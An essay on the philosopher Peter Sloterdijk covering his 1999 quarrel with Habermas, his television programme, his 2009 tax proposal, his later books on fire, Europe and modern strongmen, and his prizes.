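On 9 September *Die Zeit* printed Sloterdijk's reply, two open letters under the heading "Critical theory is dead". He dealt with Assheuer in two or three pages, then accused Jürgen Habermas, who had praised Sloterdijk's first major book, of directing the whole campaign.

Sloterdijk wrote to Habermas, "You have talked about me with numerous people, never with me." He said that Habermas had telephoned colleagues from Hamburg to Jerusalem and pressured those who thought the lecture deserved consideration. He also accused Habermas of sending pirated copies to former students who were now journalists, with instructions on how to misread them, and of ordering the articles in *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*. Sloterdijk thought this especially shameful in a philosopher famous for his theory of open, democratic discussion. He ended by announcing that Critical Theory, a "sullen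 old woman" who had long been bedridden, had died on 2 September.

Habermas replied in *Die Zeit* on 16 September with a short piece, "Post vom bösen Geist" ("Mail from the Evil Spirit"), although *Radical Philosophy* states that he published nothing on the affair. He denied having started the controversy and said that Sloterdijk's work did not interest him. He also accused Sloterdijk of repeating Arnold Gehlen's old complaint that West German intellectuals moralised too much. He added that even Gehlen, in his bitter last years, would have hesitated to join in again with the fanfare about "trembling rotten bones", a phrase from a Nazi-era marching song that German readers of Habermas's age would have known. Thies, who did not admire the lecture, thought that this went beyond what was acceptable.

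In his published answer, Habermas only alluded to the charge that Sloterdijk was a fascist, but Thies says he "seems" to have called him a "genuine fascist" in private. Sloterdijk told a Brazilian newspaper that Habermas had called the text "genuinely fascist" in a letter to Assheuer, and that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) had printed the letter. Marques looked for it and could not find it. Van Tuinen writes that on 16 September the FAZ published a facsimile of a letter from Habermas to journalists, after Habermas had at first denied that it existed. There was very probably a letter, but the evidence that Habermas used the word "fascist" is Sloterdijk's account and hearsay. Mohr, not Habermas, spoke of fascism in print, when describing Sloterdijk's rhetoric. Sloterdijk also accused Habermas of using "fascist" tactics to discredit him, according to a report quoted by the blog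 Jahsonic in *Critical Theory is dead*.

The letter supports part of Sloterdijk's complaint, since Habermas had been working against him behind the scenes. Prospect's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that people had often accused Habermas of policing the limits of German public debate. But although Habermas urged journalists to attack the lecture, he did not write their articles, and Assheuer and Mohr could have misread Sloterdijk on their own. Tugendhat also questioned the idea that critics first needed an author's consent.

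The quarrel ran until October, and at its height the FAZ printed an article about it every day. On 27 September *Der Spiegel* made it the cover story, with a picture of a heroic statue in the style of Hitler's favourite sculptor, surrounded by Hitler, Nietzsche, Superman, Dolly the cloned sheep and the computer-game heroine Lara Croft. In that issue, *Zucht und deutsche Ordnung* (Evers, Franke and Grolle, 1999) called it a very German quarrel among intellectuals. In London, *Anger as philosopher revives vocabulary of Third Reich* (Karacs, 1999) presented the two men as the country's most eminent philosophers. That description would have surprised many German professors, but it shows how much the affair had raised Sloterdijk's standing abroad.

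Both Thies and Marques think something besides genetics was at stake. Thies mentions influence over the academic list at Suhrkamp, which published both men. Marques calls the quarrel a war of succession in German philosophy, and thinks Sloterdijk alarmed people most where he repeated Heidegger's view of fascism, Bolshevism and Americanism as three versions of the same drive for mastery. This may explain why the quarrel grew so large, though Tugendhat's question about *Selektion* would have needed an answer anyway. Nearly twenty years later, in a speech honouring Sloterdijk, Essbach (2017) still called some of the press coverage malicious.

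### Das Philosophische Quartett

For ten years from 2002, Sloterdijk hosted the television programme *Das Philosophische Quartett* on the public broadcaster ZDF with Rüdiger Safranski, a biographer of Heidegger and Nietzsche. The two hosts and their two guests made up the quartet. The title recalled *Das Literarische Quartett*, a popular ZDF programme in which the critic Marcel Reich-Ranicki and his colleagues had argued about new books.

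The Finnish philosophy magazine niin & näin (2010) joked that the hosts and their guests talked about almost everything except philosophy. This was a little unfair, because the programme was meant to discuss public questions. It found Sloterdijk's behaviour more surprising. Critics had often called him a narcissist, but on the programme he asked questions, listened to others and kept his comments fairly short.

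ZDF ended the programme in 2012 and gave its philosophy slot to Richard David Precht, a younger author of popular philosophy books. Precht talked to one guest at a time.

### The giving hand

On 13 June 2009, during the financial crisis and a few months before a federal election, Sloterdijk published "Die Revolution der gebenden Hand" ("The Revolution of the Giving Hand") in the FAZ. He started from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon's claim that property is theft. Critics of capitalism had long held that the rich live off those who work. Sloterdijk replied that the biggest taker was now the state, which lived off its productive citizens through income tax. He called this a "fiscal kleptocracy" and a kind of semi-socialism, and wondered why nobody was calling for a fiscal civil war.

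He proposed to cut income taxes deeply and let the well-off make up the difference with gifts. In return they would gain honour, whereas he thought they currently met only resentment. The idea follows from his complaint in *Rage and Time* that modern societies neglect pride. Giving voluntarily would let the well-off take pride in contributing, rather than just obeying the tax law.

Axel Honneth answered in *Die Zeit* on 24 September, three days before the election, under the headline "Fataler Tiefsinn aus Karlsruhe" ("Fatal Profundity from Karlsruhe"). He directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the original home of Critical Theory, and had succeeded Habermas in his chair there, so the argument looked like a continuation of the 1999 dispute. Honneth (2009) remarked on Sloterdijk's combative tone, that of a misfit and rebel, which was odd for a defence of high earners. He mainly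 objected that Sloterdijk attributed the welfare state to envy among the poor and ignored the claims of justice behind it.

Sloterdijk repeated his charges in the monthly magazine *Cicero*, in articles whose titles translate as "Kleptocracy of the State" and "Uprising of the Performers". In 2010 he collected his contributions in a book, *Die nehmende Hand und die gebende Seite* ("The Taking Hand and the Giving Side"). According to *niin & näin*, his harshest opponents by then considered him irrevocably conservative or even neoliberal.

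Honneth had the stronger argument. Sloterdijk is right that tax offices treat people as debtors and that many taxpayers would like some thanks. But a pension or a hospital needs the same money every year, whether or not people feel generous, and each donor has a reason to wait for others to give. Americans give a lot to charity by international standards, but their donations come to roughly two per cent of national income. Donors would also gain power, because they could choose what to pay for. A poor patient who had a right to treatment under the tax state would then depend on whether a rich person cared about the disease.

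### Exaggeration and celebrity

Sloterdijk describes his way of presenting ideas as "hyperbolic" and thinks that a writer has to exaggerate to get attention. That is a reasonable defence when readers can tell how much he is exaggerating, as with "fiscal civil war", which nobody took for a call to arms. It is harder to tell how much of the tax proposal itself he meant literally, and readers of the Elmau lecture could not even agree on which way he was exaggerating.

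Other philosophers and critics had already raised this problem in 1999. Martin Seel warned that a philosopher who takes refuge in literature when things get difficult talks himself out of philosophy. Karl Heinz Bohrer called Sloterdijk's work mythology, a new kind of theoretical literature without a theory, but still thought it deserved serious attention.

The philosopher Andreas Dorschel argues that Sloterdijk's real innovation was to bring the principles of celebrity into philosophy. This is partly true. The 1999 affair introduced Sloterdijk to people who had never read *Spheres*, and he did not avoid the attention that followed. The left-wing weekly Jungle World mocked an interview in which the tabloid *Bild* asked him why we need philosophy. He replied that we do not need luxury hotels either, but that people are made for luxury. The magazine took this for vanity, but he was also putting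 his defence of comfort from *Foams* in simple terms.

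## What has he done since leaving Karlsruhe, and how has his work been honoured?

Sloterdijk stopped running the Karlsruhe school in 2015 but continued to teach there. London Speaker Bureau, an agency that books him for talks, dates the end of his professorship to 2017. Suhrkamp now calls him professor emeritus. The Collège de France still introduces him as rector in Karlsruhe, although its biography gives 2015 as the end of his rectorship. He has retired, and institutions that use the old titles are probably copying old biographies.

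He kept publishing at much the same rate. Between 2017 and 2022 he brought out essays on religion, a second volume of notebooks, a book that treats religion as a kind of poetry, a collection of interviews about the pandemic and a study of the colour grey. The last grew out of Paul Cézanne's remark that nobody is a painter until they have painted grey, which Sloterdijk applied to philosophers. In 2023 he published a third volume of notebooks, drawn from the notes he has written every morning for about half a century.

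### Fire

*Die Reue des Prometheus* ("Prometheus's Remorse", 2023) starts from Karl Marx's idea that human beings have to organise their "metabolism with nature", the exchange of materials that keeps them alive. Marx thought labour was the most important part of it. Sloterdijk adds fire, which in the Greek myth Prometheus stole from the gods and gave to people. Muscles limit what labour can do, but a fire keeps providing energy as long as somebody feeds it. For most of history people fed it with wood, which grows back. Then they began to burn coal and oil, the underground forests of earlier ages, and modern comfort depends on these fuels. Sloterdijk thinks Prometheus would now regret his gift.

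He put this more bluntly in interviews. The headline of Cohen's *„Die pyrotechnische Kultur geht gewaltsam vor“*, a conversation in the weekly *Der Freitag*, quotes him saying that "pyrotechnic culture" proceeds by violence. Another headline was *„Wir sterben lieber aus, als auf Überfluss zu verzichten“* ("We would rather die out than give up abundance"). These remarks are in tension with his defence of comfort in *Foams*. The two views are consistent only if people can live comfortably while burning less fuel, and solar panels and wind turbines make that more likely than the headlines suggest.

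### Europe

The Collège de France, a Paris institution whose professors give free public lectures, invited Sloterdijk to hold its annual chair on "The Invention of Europe through Languages and Cultures" for 2023–2024. It had created the chair with the French Ministry of Culture. He gave his opening lecture, *Le continent sans qualités* (2024), on 4 April. The guests at his June seminars included the political scientist Gilles Kepel and the literary scholar Robert Pogue Harrison. *The object of hatred* (Sloterdijk and Mannoni, 2024), a session he shared with his French translator, dealt with hostility to the West and "leukophobia", an aversion to white people.

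A revised version of the opening lecture became the first chapter of *Der Kontinent ohne Eigenschaften* (2024). The title alludes to Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*. Robert Hughes's English translation came out in 2026, according to Progressive Geographies' *Peter Sloterdijk, The Continent Without Qualities* (2026).

Sloterdijk thinks critics of Europe, who keep declaring it finished, mostly exaggerate. In the summary accompanying the Collège de France's *Publication of the opening lecture by Pr Peter Sloterdijk* (2024), he describes the European Union as an unforeseen political improvisation. Half a billion people live in a very large political body that has neither the convictions nor the bearing of an empire. Europeans lack concepts for it, so they mistake it for a failed great power.

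His explanation is historical. Das Goetheanum's *Europe’s Next Move* reports his view that Europe has gone through all of imperialism and come out with a "tragic consciousness", cured of the desire to possess. In his account, the United States has been thinking imperially for a century, and the "Russian demon" has woken up again. He recommends Europe to visiting aliens as the most peaceful place to land. He also thinks people misuse the word "nationalism". Before 1914 about ten European nations wanted to be empires, and he calls this ambition "national-imperialism". He sees what has returned in recent years as popular resentment of capital cities that absorb the strength of their countries.

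Sloterdijk arranges much of the book as a series of lessons, each about a "book" that Europeans have written or lived by. One covers Oswald Spengler's prophecy of Western decline and how it came true. Another covers confession and telling the truth about oneself, returning to autobiography, the subject of his thesis. A further lesson covers ships, globes and surplus sons, presumably the young men for whom Europe had no place.

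The idea of a continent that has outgrown conquest is attractive, and it describes Germany well. It fits France a little less well, since France still governs territories in the Caribbean and the Pacific. It also leaves open what such a continent, which may still need an army, should do when others have not outgrown conquest. In *Bleibt jetzt nur der Bruch mit den USA?* (January 2026), Die Zeit asked a large group of intellectuals, including Sloterdijk, whether only a break with the United States remained. Germany, France and the Netherlands had just sent troops to Greenland to protect Danish territory, partly against the United States, their own ally.

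### The Prince and His Heirs

In March 2026 Sloterdijk published *Der Fürst und seine Erben* ("The Prince and His Heirs"), subtitled "On Great Men in the Age of Ordinary People". The cover shows Donald Trump in the Renaissance clothes of Cesare Borgia, the ruthless son of a pope. The publisher, Suhrkamp, made the picture with ChatGPT, according to the book's imprint page.

Sloterdijk begins by asking why anyone should talk about princes again. The simplest answer is that Vladimir Putin and Trump are in power at the same time. He calls this a scandal for everyone who believed that modern societies learn and would grow out of their imperialist tantrums. He also mentions Xi Jinping, Narendra Modi and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Together, these leaders revive an old worry that the world has never really got beyond the royal solution of embodying power in one person.

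Sloterdijk thinks the last two centuries fit badly with the usual story that presidents and prime ministers come after kings. He compares the period to a television series with cliffhangers, because no law ensures that the man who follows a deposed king will be content to be a president, and he often turns out to be a king under another title. The French set the pattern when they executed Louis XVI in January 1793 and by 1804 had an emperor, a grander kind of ruler than any they had known. Sloterdijk adds that a carpenter could explain the difference between the two systems, since a monarchy sends him a throne to upholster and a republic orders a chair for whoever presides over the ministers.

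He finds the same pattern outside Europe. The United Nations began with 50 states and now has 193, many of them former colonies. This made the twentieth century a golden age for constitutional lawyers, but he repeats the sarcastic remark that founding a new state often meant advertising a vacancy for a despot.

This leads him to Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official who wrote *The Prince* in 1513. Sloterdijk is interested mainly in one phrase from the book, *potere essere non buono*, "to be able to be not good". Machiavelli thought that a ruler surrounded by bad men must be capable of being as bad as they are. He had seen what happened otherwise in 1498, when he was in the crowd as Florence hanged and burned the friar Savonarola, who had dominated the city by preaching and had no soldiers. Sloterdijk stresses that this kind of badness is a skill. Everyone has the disposition, but a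 ruler has to practise and refine it. This applies the theory of practice from *You Must Change Your Life* to tyrants, and it is a good reading of Machiavelli, who wrote his book as a course of instruction.

The book's main question is who has the last word in politics. Since the French Revolution, the official answer has been the people, to whom jurists transferred the "sovereignty" that had belonged to the king. Sloterdijk thinks this has not solved the problem, because a modern population is too mixed to convincingly play the part of a single person who decides. Speakers therefore come forward to play that part for the people, with messages that amount to "I am all of you". Sloterdijk quotes a slogan that the Austrian far-right politician Herbert Kickl coined for Jörg Haider, "They are against him because he is for you."

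That is a sharp description of how such leaders talk. But the argument assumes that somebody must have the last word, which is itself a rather monarchical idea. The people who wrote democratic constitutions tried to make sure that nobody would have it for long. A court can overrule a president, a parliament can change the law, and voters can dismiss the government. Sloterdijk knows this, and describes the republican principle that people may hold the highest office in the state only temporarily. In a footnote, he remarks that the American constitution and the French one of 1958 leave presidents some of the powers of a monarch, and that Trump has pushed these powers so far in his second term that he has caused a crisis of the system. The footnote may be closer to the truth than the main text, because it explains why some democracies are more exposed than others.

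Sloterdijk does not claim to be original. He lists many recent books on autocrats, beginning with Anne Applebaum's, and says he has only slightly shifted the perspective. In the English summary of *The Prince and His Heirs* on its website, Suhrkamp treats Trump, Modi and Xi as pupils who have learned Machiavelli's lesson. But Trump and Modi won contested elections, while Xi rose through a party that allows none, and a reader who wants to know how to remove such rulers needs to distinguish these cases.

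### Clowns and little Napoleons

Jan Opielka's favourable review for Swiss public radio SRF, *«Der Fürst und seine Erben»*, highlights Sloterdijk's remarks on Trump. Sloterdijk calls Trump less a politician than a dealer, and most of all "a clown who plays the dictator". He takes this tone from Victor Hugo, who attacked Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte in the 1852 pamphlet *Napoléon le Petit* ("Napoleon the Little"). Louis-Napoléon, Napoleon's nephew, had been elected president of France in 1848 and had overthrown the republic three years later.

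Sloterdijk credits Hugo with discovering the "banality of the great" a century before Hannah Arendt wrote of the "banality of evil" after watching the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. He writes that it is hard to grasp how such small and inconspicuous people can do such boundless harm together. Seeing this produces a sense of the absurd, and Arendt did laugh while reading the Eichmann files.

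Opielka calls the book a bittersweet pleasure and finds encouragement in it. He reasons that if the great are banal, ordinary people can see through them and recognise that every person is a king or queen, with a dignity nobody may violate. This is a decent thought, but it does not answer Sloterdijk's own question, because dignity limits what a ruler may do to a citizen without deciding who rules. Ridicule also failed to remove Louis-Napoléon, who made himself emperor in the year of Hugo's pamphlet and ruled until he lost a war with Prussia in 1870.

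The book also returns to cynicism, the theme that made Sloterdijk famous. In June he spoke about the new cynicism of the powerful at phil.Cologne, a philosophy festival. Moench (2026) wrote in the headline of *Peter Sloterdijk bei der phil.Cologne* that these rulers regard even atomic bombs as tools. Trump and Putin are open about their cynicism and don't seem melancholy, unlike the cynics he described in 1983.

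By Sloterdijk's count, the book had sold more than 35,000 copies by the summer, not far behind the early sales of the *Critique*. He had spent three months touring Germany to discuss it, and complained that people read "highly selectively", taking in only the pages that suited their mindset.

### At the Panthéon

On 3 June 2026 Sloterdijk lectured on Victor Hugo at the Panthéon, the Paris monument where France buries its great figures. The lecture was part of a series that the magazine Le Grand Continent had started that spring with the office that runs France's national monuments, according to its *Peter Sloterdijk hommage au Panthéon à Victor Hugo* (2026). In each lecture, a French-speaking European author speaks about one of the people honoured in the building. Sloterdijk's was the third, after ones on the historian Marc Bloch and on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and it was fully booked. William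 Marx, professor of comparative literature at the Collège de France, introduced him.

News.at's *Sloterdijk* (2026) quotes the speech's culminating claim that even in a world of relapses "a realpolitik of humanity" patiently prevails. *Realpolitik* normally means politics without moral illusions, so Sloterdijk was using a word associated with Machiavelli to describe Hugo's kind of politics. The conclusion is more hopeful than his book on princes would suggest. Hugo's own case is some evidence for it, since he outlived the Second Empire and the Third Republic buried him in the Panthéon in 1885.

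### The Handelsblatt interview

That summer two journalists from the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* visited Sloterdijk at his country house in the Drôme, in southern France. News.at reprinted their long interview on 2 September, headlined with his remark that liberalism as people knew it will not come back. He dismissed questions about Chancellor Friedrich Merz as too small.

Asked which of Germany's troubles he would put first, Sloterdijk went back to November 1918. Most Germans had never seen an enemy soldier on their own soil, so they found the defeat hard to imagine, and many came to believe that mutineers and rebels had cheated the country of victory. Sloterdijk concludes that fascism consists of denying defeat. When the interviewers compared this with car and machine workers who feel cheated because the world no longer wants their products, he agreed that "psychopolitical explosive"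 was building up, above all among older workers. Losing customers is much less terrible than losing a war, but he is surely right that people in both situations look for someone who betrayed them.

News.at says Sloterdijk is now preoccupied with artificial intelligence, the weakness of democracy and the return of geopolitics. He wants to find answers on all three without giving in to an apocalyptic view of the world. On AI, he claims that the technology companies could end up as losers from the disruption they have caused. When interviewers listed AI among Germany's troubles, as a force that is redefining the relation between labour and capital, he began his reply with the First World War instead.

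### The last public philosopher?

Jürgen Habermas died in early 2026, aged ninety-six. *Die Zeit* complained that German debate had lost its intellectual centre with the deaths of Habermas and the poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger, and the *Handelsblatt* thought that not much was left except Sloterdijk. Sloterdijk still comments publicly on German politics. Before the federal election of February 2025, he told the *Berliner Zeitung* how he would vote and said that the "party plague" destroys democracy as much as extremism does (*„Die Partei-Pest zerstört die Demokratie genauso wie der Extremismus“*). In July 2026 he found Germany's citizens politically immature, according to a headline in the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* (*Mangelhaftes Demokratiebewusstsein*).

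Compact's *What the Tech Right Learned From Habermas* mentions that, days before Habermas died, someone saw Sloterdijk at a symposium in the Alps that the anti-democratic American blogger Curtis Yarvin also attended. Attending the same symposium is not evidence that they agree, and Sloterdijk was about to publish a book against strongmen.

### Prizes

The Collège de France lists thirteen prizes between 1993 and 2021, four of them from 2008 alone. Most reward him as a writer:

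| What the prize rewards | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Essays | Ernst Robert Curtius (1993), Friedrich Märker (2000), Charles Veillon (2008), Ludwig Börne (2013) |
| Scholarly prose | Sigmund Freud (2005) |
| Criticism | Lessing (2008), German architects' association BDA, for architectural criticism (2009) |
| Business books | Financial Times Deutschland (2005) |
| Public speaking | Cicero (2008) |
| Philosophy | Christian Kellerer (2001), Helmuth Plessner (2017) |
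| Politics and society | Mendelssohn, for social responsibility (2008), European Prize for Political Culture (2021) |

Only two of his thirteen honours are specifically for philosophy. That would suit critics who consider him a man of letters rather than a philosopher. He does not seem to mind, and calls himself a "philosophical writer". The architects' prize is the most unexpected, though it makes sense given that he wrote *Spheres*.

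The speeches at his award ceremonies suggest what his admirers value. When the Fondation Charles Veillon in Lausanne gave him its European essay prize, Martin Meyer, who ran the arts pages of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, called him an "enlightener by observation". The literary scholar Hans Ulrich Gumbrecht titled his tribute at the Börne ceremony "Wakefulness". Sloterdijk called his own speech there "Reflections of a No Longer Unpolitical Man", after *Reflections of a Nonpolitical Man*, which Thomas Mann wrote during the First World War and later moved away from.

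The ZKM in Karlsruhe marked one of his birthdays with a symposium, published as *»Von Morgenröten, die noch nicht geleuchtet haben«* ("Of Dawns That Have Not Yet Shone"). Peter Weibel, then the centre's director, recalled that Sloterdijk had shaken philosophy with the first sentence of the *Critique*, in which he wrote that philosophy had been dying for a century but could not die. Sloterdijk received honorary doctorates from universities in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, in 2011 and Timișoara, Romania, in 2023.
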